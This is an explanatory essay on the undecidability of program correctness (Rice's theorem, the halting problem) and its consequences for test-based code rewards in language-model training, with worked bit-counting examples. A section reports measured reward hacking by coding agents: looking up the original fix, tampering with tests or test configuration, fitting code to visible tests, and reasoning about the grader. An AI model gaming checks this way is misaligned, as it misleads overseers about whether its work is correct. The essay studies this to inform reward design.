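# Undecidability of program correctness and what it means for code rewards

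## Programs, specifications and code rewards

The undecidability of program correctness is a result in computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions an algorithm can answer. Loosely stated, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and accept it exactly when the program is correct. The result dates from the early 1950s, and for a long time it mattered mostly to people who build tools for finding bugs. It now also matters to people who train language models to write code, because the usual training method reinforces whatever programs an automatic checker accepts, including any that are incorrect.

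### How reinforcement learning on code works

A language model receives a task, such as "write a function that counts the 1 bits of a non-negative integer", and writes a program. A checker, an algorithm that always halts and either accepts or rejects, then gives the program a score called the code reward, typically 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring programs more likely. Since the model can write many programs for one task, each with some probability, researchers treat it as a probability distribution over programs and call it a policy.

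DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave the details for one well-known case. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples 16 outputs for each question, scores them r₁ to r₁₆, and computes for each an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. Two other terms in the objective limit the size of each update and penalise drift from a reference model. For competition programming tasks, the accuracy part of the reward came from running the program on predefined test cases, and another part rewarded correct formatting.

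Suppose 4 of the 16 programs pass, ignoring formatting. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If one of the four passing programs is wrong, it still gets +1.73, because correctness affects the formula only through the score. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, the group provides no training signal, because a group carries gradient only when its rewards differ (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*).

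So everything hangs on the checker. The standard one runs tests. Write C for the submitted program and T for a list of tests, each an input Iⱼ with its expected output Oⱼ:

R(C, T) = 1 if running C on Iⱼ gives Oⱼ for every test in T, and 0 otherwise

*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) and *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) both define the reward this way for an "ideal" test suite, which is a strong assumption. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a working skeleton of about two dozen lines. It writes the program and the tests into a temporary directory, runs them with a three-second limit, and returns 1.0 if the tests pass and 0.0 if they fail or the time runs out.

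A checker need not run the program. *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared a test-based reward with four that only read the text: whether code can be extracted from the model's output, whether it parses, how it scores on Pylint (a tool that flags likely mistakes and poor style), and how closely it resembles a reference solution. For one model, DiffuCoder, training on the Pylint score gave 67.1 on the HumanEval benchmark, against 53.9 for training on tests. On the harder LiveCodeBench the gain was only from 14.9 to 15.5, and for a second model the benefits were less consistent. Pylint does not check whether a program does what it is meant to do. Its score probably worked better here because on hard tasks nearly every program fails the tests and gets the same reward, while a graded style score still varies. A reward can therefore be useful for training without being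 a good measure of correctness, and the reverse also holds.

### Counting 1 bits

In binary the number 13 is 1101, which has three 1 bits. Programmers call this quantity the population count, and it turns up in data compression, cryptography and chess programs. Microsoft's *Bit Fiddling* gives the plain method: add the lowest bit to a running total, shift the number right by one place, stop at zero. In Python, whose integers can be of any size:

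```python
def count_ones(n):
    total = 0
    while n > 0:
        total += n & 1    # add the lowest bit
        n >>= 1           # drop the lowest bit
    return total
```

When the input is 13, n goes through 6, 3, 1, 0 while the total goes through 1, 1, 2, 3. A short argument proves the program correct on the infinitely many other inputs without running any tests. At the start of every pass, the total plus the number of 1 bits still in n equals the number of 1 bits in the original input. Each pass removes the last bit of n and adds it to the total, which preserves the equality. After as many passes as the input has binary digits, n is zero, so the total is the answer.

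A second program differs in one line:

```python
def count_64(n):
    total = 0
    for _ in range(64):
        total += n & 1
        n >>= 1
    return total
```

The program that counts the 1s in an integer's binary form by looping 64 times is a genuine attempt at the problem. *Pop goes the...population count?*, a blog post on the same problem, mentions this loop as one way to handle an unsigned 64-bit value, and it is correct for such values. In ten tests, on the inputs 0, 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 255, 256, 1,000 and 1,000,000, the program returns 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 1, 8, 1, 6 and 7, all correct. On 2⁶⁴, which is a 1 followed by 64 zeros in binary, it returns 0 instead of 1. It undercounts on every integer from 2⁶⁴ up.

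A million more tests would not have helped if they all lay below 2⁶⁴. For any finite list of tests, there is a wrong program that passes by looking up the listed inputs in a table and returning 0 for everything else. Passing tests is evidence about the tested inputs. Extending that evidence to all inputs requires a further fact about the program, like the one used in the argument about the running total above.

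Real test lists are often short. MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises that researchers use for training, has an average of 3.1 tests per task, while an extended version, MBPP+, has 105.4. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) sampled programs from an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that about 15% of those that passed the MBPP tests failed the extra ones. In an audit of 2,821 cases in which training had rewarded such a program, 47.57% were definitely wrong code (with a wide interval, 36.4% to 60.5%). Much of the rest had other causes, including extra tests that rejected correct code. Zhang also points out that a fixed suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time, so the error does not average out over training as random noise would.

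### Specifications, correct programs and the two errors

A program is correct or wrong relative to a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must output for each input. The specification can be a formula, such as one requiring the output b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + … when n = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … and every bᵢ is 0 or 1. It can also be a reference program, such as `count_ones`, whose output the program being checked must match. A program is correct if it halts on every allowed input with an output the specification permits.

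Under that definition, a program that never gives a false answer can still be incorrect because it fails to halt. Without its shift, for example, `count_ones` returns 0 for 0 and runs forever on any other input. Correctness also depends on which inputs the specification allows. `count_64` would be correct if the specification covered only integers below 2⁶⁴, but here it covers all non-negative integers, so `count_64` is wrong.

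A checker makes a false acceptance when it accepts a wrong program and a false rejection when it rejects a correct one. The usual terms in machine-learning papers are false positive and false negative. A checker is sound if it makes no false acceptances and complete if it makes no false rejections. An exact checker is both, so it accepts every correct program and no others.

Here are the results of running two checkers on five bit-counting programs. The first checker runs the ten tests with a three-second limit. The second accepts a submission only if its text matches `count_ones` character for character.

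| Submitted program | Correct? | Ten tests, three seconds | Text match |
|---|---|---|---|
| `count_ones` | yes | accepts | accepts |
| Loop that clears the lowest 1 bit on each pass | yes | accepts | rejects (false rejection) |
| Counts down from n² to zero, then runs `count_ones` | yes | rejects (false rejection) | rejects (false rejection) |
| `count_64` | no | accepts (false acceptance) | rejects |
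| `count_ones` without the shift | no | rejects | rejects |

The test-based checker is neither sound nor complete. It rejects the countdown program only because a million squared is too many steps to run in three seconds. Text matching is sound but far from complete. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a checker that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound, but both checkers are useless. Papers also use these terms differently. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, for instance, uses "sound" to describe tests that agree with the reference solution, which is a much weaker property than having no false acceptances.

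Both errors are common in practice, at least in SWE-Gym, the one collection where someone has measured them together. Its training tasks come from GitHub, and each pairs a bug report with the hidden tests from the change that fixed the bug. Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of 2,001 tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes. In one, the test relied on a private method that the bug report never mentions, so a programmer could fix the bug and still score zero. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests, 26.1% were wrong and another 37.3% remained undetermined. Two language models made the judgments, and an error counted only if it showed up in an actual run. Two of the researchers rechecked by hand a sample of 15 patches judged to be false acceptances; one agreed on 10 and the other on 12. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution, but the checker is still unreliable.

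### Decidable questions and the halting problem

Whether enough engineering could replace these faulty test suites with an exact checker is a question about decidability.

A yes-or-no question about a family of cases is decidable if one algorithm always halts and gives the right answer for every case. "Does this program text contain the word `while`?" is decidable. So is "Does this program return the right answers on these ten inputs within a million steps?", because an algorithm can run the program and check. The definition applies to families of cases because, for any single program, either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer.

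The best-known undecidable question is the halting problem: does a given program eventually stop when run on a given input? The argument that no algorithm can answer it takes only a few lines and derives from a paper Alan Turing published in January 1937. Martin Davis named the problem in the 1950s.

Suppose there were an algorithm `halts(p, x)` that always stops and always correctly reports whether program p halts on input x. A program is a piece of text, and a program can take text as input, so it makes sense to ask what p does when its input is its own text. Now write this:

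```python
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass          # loop forever
    return 0
```

Let c be the text of `contrary`, including the code for `halts`, and run `contrary` on c. The call `halts(c, c)` must return true or false. If it returns true, `contrary` enters the endless loop and does not halt on c, so the answer was wrong. If it returns false, `contrary` skips the loop and returns 0, so it halts on c and the answer was also wrong. Therefore no such algorithm exists, and for any proposed algorithm, the proof gives a specific program on which that algorithm fails.

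If a program halts, running it for long enough will show this. If it is still running, an observer can't conclude that it will never halt, because it might halt at the next step. The three-second limit rejects any program that is still running, which is why the countdown program was rejected.

It is often possible to prove that a particular program halts. `count_ones` halts on every input, for the reason given above, and termination tools have proved the same of certain routines in Windows device drivers. The proof rules out a single method that works for every program. Rice's theorem extends this limit from halting to correctness. The University of Bristol lecture notes *Rice's theorem* explain that, as a result, real tools for analysing source code sometimes miss errors and sometimes report errors that are not there. These mistakes correspond to false acceptances and false rejections, respectively.

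### What someone designing a reward wants to know

In December 2024 the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* recommended rule-based rewards, including test cases, as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". *DeepSeek-R1* took a similar position and avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because large-scale training tends to exploit them. It is reasonable to call rule-based rewards more resistant than neural reward models, but hard to call them resistant outright when a quarter of the patches that pass one test suite are wrong.

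It is unclear how much damage such errors do. Chuyifei Zhang trained identical models on the original MBPP tests and on the larger suite, and after 400 steps the models trained on the larger suite scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on held-out tasks. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training, and untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang and colleagues removed or repaired tasks whose tests reject correct fixes, and training a 9-billion-parameter model on the audited tasks raised its scores on two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the false acceptances made no detectable difference. However, these are small models and short runs, and a stronger model trained for longer may settle on wrong programs that a small model rarely writes.

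Can anyone build a code reward that no model can exploit, however capable the model is and however long it trains, and what would they have to give up to build it?

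## Why no algorithm accepts exactly the correct programs

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic property for every program in a general-purpose language. This applies to correctness under nearly every specification.

A semantic property depends only on what a program computes. Let f_p be the function that program p computes, with f_p(n) undefined if p does not halt on n. A property is semantic if any two programs p and q with f_p = f_q either both have it or both lack it. Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science's *Universality and uncomputability* (2019) illustrates this with two C programs, one that returns `2*k` and one that starts from 0 and repeatedly adds 2 in a loop. Both double their input, so a semantic property holds for both or for neither. "Contains the variable `k`" is not semantic because it holds for only one of them.

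A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. A general-purpose language is one that can express any computation a computer can perform, given enough memory. Textbooks usually prove Rice's theorem for Turing machines, the abstract computers of Turing's 1937 paper, but it holds for any general-purpose language. *Kleene, Rogers and Rice Theorems Revisited in C and in Bash* (2007) states and proves it directly for C programs.

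Correctness on the bit-counting task meets all of these conditions. It depends only on outputs and halting, `count_ones` is correct, `count_64` is wrong, and Python is a general-purpose language. The exceptions are specifications nobody would train on. If no program can meet the specification, for example because it requires a solution to the halting problem, a checker that rejects everything is exact. A checker that accepts everything is exact if the specification allows no inputs, because every program then meets it.

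Henry Gordon Rice proved the theorem in his doctoral thesis at Syracuse University, which Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Henry G. Rice* dates to 1951. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) is the published version and concerns programs that print sets of numbers. Roughly, Rice argued that if an algorithm could decide whether a program's set has some property, one procedure could list all the programs whose sets have it, and another could list all the rest. But a procedure must put a program on its list after checking only finitely many of the numbers it prints, and the program might go on to print every non-negative integer. Rice used this to prove that any such list, unless it is empty, includes the programs that print all the non-negative integers. If some programs have the property and others lack it, neither list is empty, so those programs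 would be on both, which is impossible. He also showed that the result holds even if the checker only has to be right about programs that always halt.

### The proof for the bit counter

There is a shorter proof by way of the halting problem. Let M be any program together with a fixed input, so that M either halts or runs forever. From the text of M, write a new program:

```python
def t(n):
    run(M)                # run M to the end and ignore its output
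    return count_ones(n)
```

`t` is correct exactly when M halts. If M halts, `t` gets past its first line on every input and returns the right count. If M runs forever, `t` never returns anything.

Suppose someone had an exact checker for bit counting. To find out whether M halts, they could write down the text of `t`, give it to the checker and read the answer, without ever running `t`. Since the checker always halts and is always right, this would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Therefore, no exact checker for bit counting exists.

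M can be an ordinary program. Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose M goes through these even numbers in order and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes. Then `t` is a correct bit counter if the conjecture is false and a wrong one if it is true, so an exact checker would settle the conjecture from a dozen lines of Python. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) bases its whole proof on such searches. There M looks for a whole-number solution to a polynomial equation, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell in general whether such an equation has one. The proof's formal version, in the Rocq proof assistant, takes that fact as its only axiom. The difficulty therefore extends beyond programs that take their own text as input, the kind used in the halting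 proof.

### The general proof

That argument hardly depended on counting bits. Let S be any non-trivial semantic property, and let `loop` be a program that never halts on any input. Either `loop` has S or it lacks S.

Suppose `loop`, which never halts, lacks S. Because S is non-trivial, some program b has it. Let T be the program that, on input n, runs M and then runs b on n. If M halts, T computes the same function as b, so T has S because S is semantic. If M runs forever, T computes the same function as `loop`, so T lacks S. An algorithm that decides S could therefore be used to decide whether M halts.

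If `loop` has S, we choose a program b that lacks S and build T in the same way. T then has S exactly when M runs forever, so we reverse the answer. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) gives the proof in this form for a minimal language called WHILE. When S is correctness, `loop` lacks it, because a program that never halts is wrong for any specification with at least one allowed input.

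The proof also shows why the theorem needs each condition. If the property were not semantic, T could compute the same function as b and still differ from it with respect to S. If the property were trivial, there might be no b to choose. And if the language could not express "run M" for an arbitrary M, or if the checker could refuse to answer for T, the proof would fail. Anyone who wants an exact checker has to drop one of these conditions. For correctness, the practical options are to restrict the language or to let the checker decline to answer for some programs.

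### A program that defeats a given checker

A proof by contradiction gives little idea of where a real checker would go wrong. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) has a different proof that does. It relies on Kleene's second recursion theorem, which guarantees that a program can make use of its own complete text. (Programs that print their own source code are the familiar example.) Applied to bit counting, the idea gives this:

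```python
def contrary_count(n):
    if checker(MY_TEXT):      # the complete text of this program
        return count_64(n)
    return count_ones(n)
```

If the checker accepts this program, the program behaves like `count_64` and is wrong. If the checker rejects it, the program behaves like `count_ones` and is correct. The checker errs in both cases, and this holds for any checker that always halts.

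The text-matching checker rejects `contrary_count` because its text differs from that of `count_ones`. `contrary_count` then counts bits correctly on every input, so the rejection is false.

The checker with ten tests and a three-second limit never finishes its first test. That test runs `contrary_count`, which calls the checker on the same text, which starts the first test again, and so on. The outermost time limit runs out first, so the checker rejects the program. An ordinary call to `contrary_count` takes three seconds and returns the right answer, so this is also a false rejection.

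Adding `contrary_count` to a list of accepted programs would fix this one error, but applying the same construction to the repaired checker gives a new program on which it fails.

### Checking against a reference program

Many coding tasks come with a reference solution, but comparing a submission with another program instead of a formula does not avoid undecidability. Two programs are equivalent if they halt on the same inputs and give the same output on each of those inputs. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether any two programs are equivalent. With `count_ones` as one of the two, it would accept a submission exactly when the submission computes the bit count. It would then be an exact checker for bit counting. No such checker exists, so program equivalence is undecidable.

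This argument also shows that equivalence is undecidable even when one of the programs is fixed and fully understood. For example, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) shows that no algorithm can decide whether a given program computes n + 1. Gabriele Röger's Basel lecture *Rice’s theorem* covers the general case, "does this machine compute the function f?", and notes that full automation of software verification is impossible.

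A reference program makes exact checking no easier than a formula does. For bit counting, the formula b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + … and the program `count_ones` give the same output for every input, so the same submissions are correct under both, and an exact checker for one would also be an exact checker for the other. A reference program is still useful because it computes the expected output for any test input.

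Even with unlimited time, no checker can accept every correct bit counter without also accepting some wrong ones. Suppose one could, though it might run forever on wrong programs. For any program M, consider the program that, on input n, runs M for n steps, loops forever if M has halted by then, and otherwise returns `count_ones(n)`. This program is correct exactly when M never halts, so the checker would eventually accept it if M runs forever. If M halts, running M would eventually show that. Running M and the checker side by side would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

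Some undecidable properties can still be confirmed when they hold. One is "returns 0 on input 0", which anyone can confirm by running the program. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* states the general rule that every non-trivial semantic property is at least as hard to decide as either "M halts" or "M never halts".

### The theorem for program analysers and verifiers

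Practical tools rarely check whether a program is fully correct and more often establish something weaker, such as a range for its output. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, extends Rice's theorem to such tools. It starts from a fixed set of assertions about programs, which might include "whenever the program halts, its output is between 0 and 64". `count_64` satisfies this assertion, but `count_ones` does not, because 2⁶⁵ − 1 has 65 ones.

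They study two kinds of tool that always halt. A program analyser takes a program and returns one assertion from the stock. A program verifier, as they use the term, takes a program and an assertion and answers "true" or "don't know", so it works like a checker whose specification is part of the input.

An analyser is sound if the assertion it returns is always true of the program, and precise if that assertion also implies every other true assertion in the set of available assertions. A verifier is sound if it answers "true" only for true assertions, and precise if it also answers "true" for all of them. "Precise" for a verifier therefore means the same as "exact" for a checker.

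They prove that, for semantic assertions, a sound and precise tool exists only if the set of assertions is trivial, meaning that each one holds of every program or of none. For verifiers, the theorem assumes, mildly, that the verifier can prove at least one assertion about each program and that whenever it proves an assertion, it also proves any weaker one in the set. So a precise tool can confirm "the output, if there is one, is a number" in a language where that is true of every program, but it can confirm very little else.

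The range assertion above fails the test because a program that runs M and then returns 65 satisfies "whenever the program halts, its output is between 0 and 64" exactly when M never halts. The assertion does not require the program to halt, so correctness is undecidable even when it means only that the program never gives a wrong answer.

Precise tools exist for some assertions that are not semantic. A program that measures source length is a precise analyser for assertions of the form "this text has at most k characters". Running a program for k steps is a precise verifier for "halts on input 0 within k steps". But no analyser can always return the smallest such k, or report that there is none, because that would solve the halting problem. Cousot and colleagues use this example to show that analysis is strictly harder than verification when the set of assertions is infinite. Any analyser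 can serve as a verifier, by testing whether the assertion it returns implies the one being checked. A verifier can be converted into an analyser in general only when the set is finite.

They also prove that there is no best sound verifier for a non-trivial set of semantic assertions. If a sound verifier returns "don't know" for a true assertion about some program, a new verifier can add that one case to a list and otherwise behave as before. The new verifier is still sound and proves more. For example, the text-matching checker for bit counting can be extended to accept the version that clears the lowest 1 bit on each pass, then the next program somebody has proved correct, and so on indefinitely. I think this is the more encouraging half of the result, because a designer who can tolerate false rejections can always reduce them further.

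### Common misreadings

As with halting, the theorem rules out only a general method. Particular programs can still be proved correct, and the proof for `count_ones` still stands. Rice wrote that "of course there will exist special methods for particular functions". Even so, people often take the theorem to mean that nobody can prove a program correct, and the mistake has persisted. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko still had to argue in 2011 that, "in contrast to popular belief, proving termination is not always impossible".

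The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* applies the same misreading to AI. It argues that one agent could not work out another's decision theory from its source code, even if the other were a clone. One reply pointed out that the theorem does not prevent proofs about specific programs, and another that the same argument would stop anyone from showing anything about any program. The replies are right, though the post has a point about arbitrary source code. Designers can make an agent's code easy or hopeless to analyse, depending on whether they want others to understand it.

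*Software is infrastructure* (2025) points out that no tool can decide every property of every program fully automatically and in finite time, but that most analysis takes place in a specific setting where this general limit may not matter.

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of program text, such as whether a program parses or has fewer than 50 lines, which are decidable. But a property can fall outside the theorem and still be undecidable. The Grinnell College handout *Rice’s theorem* gives the example of whether a machine ever writes a 0 on its tape when its input is 001. No algorithm can decide this, yet it is not a semantic property, because two machines can accept the same inputs and differ in it. Requirements on running time or memory are not semantic either, though Cousot and colleagues mention an extension of the theorem by Asperti that covers some combinations of such requirements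 with semantic ones.

The theorem also doesn't give an error rate. Every checker for bit counting errs on infinitely many programs, because if it erred on only finitely many, adding a list of those exceptions would make it exact. But infinitely many programs can be a tiny share of all programs. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* proves this for halting in one standard model of Turing machines, where a fast algorithm gives the right answer on a set of machines whose share approaches 100% as the number of states grows. The algorithm succeeds because a randomly chosen machine almost always moves its head off the end of the tape. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set "almost decidable" when its undecidability can be confined to a negligible share of cases.

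Such results reveal little about a particular code reward, because models aren't trained to write random Turing machines. They do show that undecidability is compatible with a very low error rate, but it is also compatible with a high one. In SWE-Gym, a quarter of the passing patches turned out to be wrong. The rate depends on the checker and on the programs it receives, so it has to be measured.

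The theorem also applies to more capable checkers. A language model that reads a program and answers "correct" or "incorrect" is an algorithm that always halts, so it cannot be right about every program. Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science extends the limit on the halting problem to quantum computers and human beings, based on the Church–Turing thesis, the widely held but unproved view that no physical process can compute more than a Turing machine can. Randomness does not help either. If a checker tossed coins and gave the right answer for every program with probability above one half, an ordinary algorithm could try all the possible coin tosses, take the majority answer, and always be right, which the theorem rules out.

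## What undecidability implies for a code reward

The lack of an exact checker does not by itself mean that every code reward must eventually fail. The Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's Qwen language models, comes close to drawing that conclusion in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). It argues that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", and cites Rice's theorem in a footnote as independent support.

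The theorem supports only part of that claim. It shows that every checker misjudges some programs, but a fixed checker misjudges the same ones whether a weak model or a strong one submits them. Training can change how often the policy writes those programs, and that has to be measured. The Qwen Team's remedy is to keep updating the checker as the model improves. This can reduce errors on the programs the model actually writes, but each updated checker is still an algorithm, so it will still misjudge some programs.

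### Where the reported hacks come from

The Qwen Team trained Qwen-Turbo to fix bugs in GitHub projects, with a reward for passing the test suite. It then repeated the training with a monitor that read the log of each attempt (commands, network access, edits) and penalised suspicious behaviour, such as opening the original fix. On three versions of the SWE-Bench benchmark, the average share of attempts that passed the tests but also triggered the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The overall pass rate, which is the sum of the two shares, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so someone looking only at test results would have preferred the unmonitored model.

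The 0.56% figure needs some caution because the monitor that penalised hacks during training also counted them afterwards, so any shortcut it missed counts as clean. After each stage of training, the Qwen Team had a second model look for new shortcuts and added the recurring ones to the monitor's list. This helps but can't show that no undetected shortcuts remain.

It also listed seven suspicious behaviours and measured how often attempts with each one passed the tests on the training tasks, where the overall pass rate was 59.99%. The last column is a classification by cause.

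| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% | leak |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.32% | 72.34% | leak |
| Looking up the fix in outside sources | 7.03% | 61.69% | leak |
| Changing tests or expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% | tampering |
| Changing the test configuration | 8.25% | 41.47% | tampering |
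| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | too few tests |
| Reasoning about how the grader works | 8.78% | 56.39% | depends on the patch |

An exact checker would not prevent the leaks. In one logged attempt, the agent worked out which change had fixed the bug and requested its text. A patch copied from the project's own fix is probably correct, so an exact checker would accept it. The problem is how the agent obtained the patch, which no test of the program's behaviour can detect.

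Tampering is an attack on the checker's files. A designer can prevent it by keeping the tests where the agent cannot write, and whether a file has changed is a decidable question. (The category is also broad: the example of changing the tests is an agent that added a new test file to reproduce the bug.)

Fitting code to visible tests is the exploit most closely related to the theorem, because the checker accepts an incorrect program that handles only the tested inputs. But the same exploit works where correctness is decidable. Suppose the bit-counting task covered only the integers from 0 to 255 and required each answer within a second. Running all 256 inputs would settle correctness, but a checker that ran only ten would still accept a lookup table containing just those ten answers. Undecidability matters here only because it rules out replacing the test suite with an exact checker for the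 unrestricted task.

Before these measurements, the Qwen Team had removed later commits from the projects' histories and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it. After that, only retrieving the solution and looking up the fix were associated with above-average pass rates. The table does not show that the other behaviours lower the chance of passing, because agents may use them more often on hard tasks.

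### When a reward counts as hackable

The Qwen Team calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of optimising an imperfect objective and cites *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues. But that paper formally defines hackability and adds that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

Their definition compares two reward functions over a set of policies. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected scores of policy π under each. The two functions are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ with

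J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that moving from π to π′ raises one score and lowers the other. For a single coding task, let R(π) be the probability that the checker accepts the program π writes, and T(π) the probability that the program is correct. The code reward is hackable if some change of policy raises R and lowers T.

By this definition even a sound checker can give a hackable reward. The text-matching checker, which accepts only `count_ones`, is an example:

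| Policy | True success rate T | Reward R |
|---|---|---|
| A: always writes the loop that clears the lowest 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| B: writes `count_ones` half the time and `count_64` half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Moving from A to B raises the reward from 0 to 0.5 and halves the success rate, although the checker never accepts a wrong program.

The same thing happens with any checker that accepts some programs, rejects others and misjudges at least one, provided the task has both correct and wrong programs. If the checker rejects a correct program, a policy that always writes that program has T = 1 and R = 0. A policy that writes an accepted program half the time and a wrong program the other half has R of at least 0.5 and T of at most 0.5. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the reward and lowers the success rate.

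Now suppose the checker accepts a wrong program. A policy that always writes this program has T = 0 and R = 1. A policy that writes a rejected program half the time and a correct one half the time has T of at least 0.5 and R of at most 0.5. Switching from the second policy to the first again raises R and lowers T.

By Rice's theorem, every checker for bit counting misclassifies some program. So every code reward for bit counting is hackable over the set of all policies, unless it gives every program the same score and therefore provides no training signal. The same is true of any code reward for a general-purpose language.

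Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result for environments with finitely many states and actions. If two reward functions are unhackable over all policies, and neither gives every policy the same value, they must rank all policies identically. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not avoid this.

For finite sets of policies, by contrast, they show that useful unhackable pairs always exist. With one coding task and policies that each always write the same program, R can rise while T falls only if R goes from 0 to 1 and T from 1 to 0. This takes both a false rejection and a false acceptance. A sound checker never makes a false acceptance, so it is unhackable over these policies. With two tasks, a sound checker can be hackable. A policy whose programs are correct but rejected on both tasks has a total truth of 2 and a total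 reward of 0. A policy that writes an accepted program for one task and a wrong program for the other has a total truth of 1 and a total reward of 1, so switching to it raises the reward and lowers the truth.

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It treats a policy with high truth and low reward, such as policy A, as just as worrying as the reverse, though optimisation is much less likely to find the former. They suggest ignoring pairs whose true scores differ only slightly, but that does not help here. A policy that writes `count_ones` once in a hundred attempts and `count_64` otherwise has T and R of 0.01, so its true score is far below policy A's but its reward is still higher.

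Training may not move from A to B. Policy A always gets zero reward, so it produces no training signal. Suppose a policy writes the rejected but correct loop 98% of the time and `count_ones` and `count_64` 1% each. If training makes `count_ones` more likely and shrinks the other two in proportion, then when `count_ones` reaches 50%, `count_64` falls to about 0.5% and the success rate rises from 99% to 99.5%. Real updates may not shrink the other two in proportion, because the same parameters affect every program, so the share of wrong programs could grow for a while. Skalse and colleagues also warn that simple behaviour with a high true score and low reward may appear early in training and lead people to trust a reward before the true score starts to fall.

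### What a sound checker still guarantees

For any policy, the true success rate and the reward differ only through the checker's two errors:

T = R + (probability of a false rejection) − (probability of a false acceptance)

A sound checker never accepts an incorrect program, so the fraction of the policy's programs that are correct is at least the expected reward. If the expected reward is 0.93, at least 93% of the programs are correct, and if it is 1, all of them are. This holds for every policy, regardless of how capable the model is or how long it trains.

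A sound reward can still be hacked, because soundness puts a lower bound on the success rate T but doesn't prevent T from falling as the reward R rises. For example, a policy with R = 0.9 and T = 1 could change to one with R = 0.95 and T = 0.95. That change is a hack by the formal definition, but among policies with a reward of at least 0.9, no hack can lower the success rate by more than 0.1. Without soundness there is no such limit. Under the ten-test checker, a policy that always writes `count_64` gets full reward with a success rate of zero.

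Here R is the expected reward, which training only estimates from samples. The guarantee assumes that nothing tampers with the checker, and it covers only the tasks and specifications that the checker used. A sound checker can be too strict to train on, as text matching usually would be. Checkers that require a proof accept many more correct programs, and *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports a rise from 66.1% to 93.5% on one benchmark after training with such a checker.

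A simple model suggests that false rejections slow training down without reversing it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) sorts a policy's outputs into good and bad and studies how the bad share p changes under GRPO:

dp/dt = −η · (D/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

D is the share of good outputs the checker accepts minus the share of bad outputs it accepts, σ is the standard deviation of the reward, and η sets the speed. The share of outputs that are bad shrinks towards zero if D is positive and grows if D is negative. For a sound checker, D is positive as long as it accepts some of the correct programs the policy writes. If it accepts a quarter of them, the formula gives about half the speed of an exact checker early in training, when few programs are correct.

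A typical test suite also has a positive D, even though it isn't sound. This fits Zhang's finding that false acceptances did not grow during training. However, the model predicts that their share will decline, and in two of three model families it stayed flat.

The model's weakness is that it treats D as fixed. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied systematic checker errors, including accepting any answer within a certain distance of the true one. Training drove the share of wrong answers that the checker accepted close to 100%. The damage was worse when all the accepted errors lay on one side of the true answer, because the reward then pushed the trained model towards over- or underestimates. A low checker error rate at the start of training is therefore weak evidence that the rate will stay low.

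Random errors seem much less harmful than systematic ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) flipped verdicts at random at different rates and recorded the peak test score during training. With 5% of correct and 5% of wrong programs misjudged, the peak was 0.892. Rejecting half the correct programs gave 0.896, accepting half the wrong ones gave 0.878, and doing both gave 0.781. These figures come from a single random seed, and the paper warns against concluding that one kind of error is generally worse. Random flips are also an easy case, since the same wrong program doesn't pass every time. A sound checker avoids systematic false acceptances because it never accepts a wrong program, however the policy changes.

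### The program a sound checker has to reject

Undecidability can't force a false acceptance, as we can see from `contrary_count`, the program built to prove its checker wrong. If the checker accepts the program, the program is incorrect, so a sound checker has to reject it. The program is then correct, which makes the error a false rejection.

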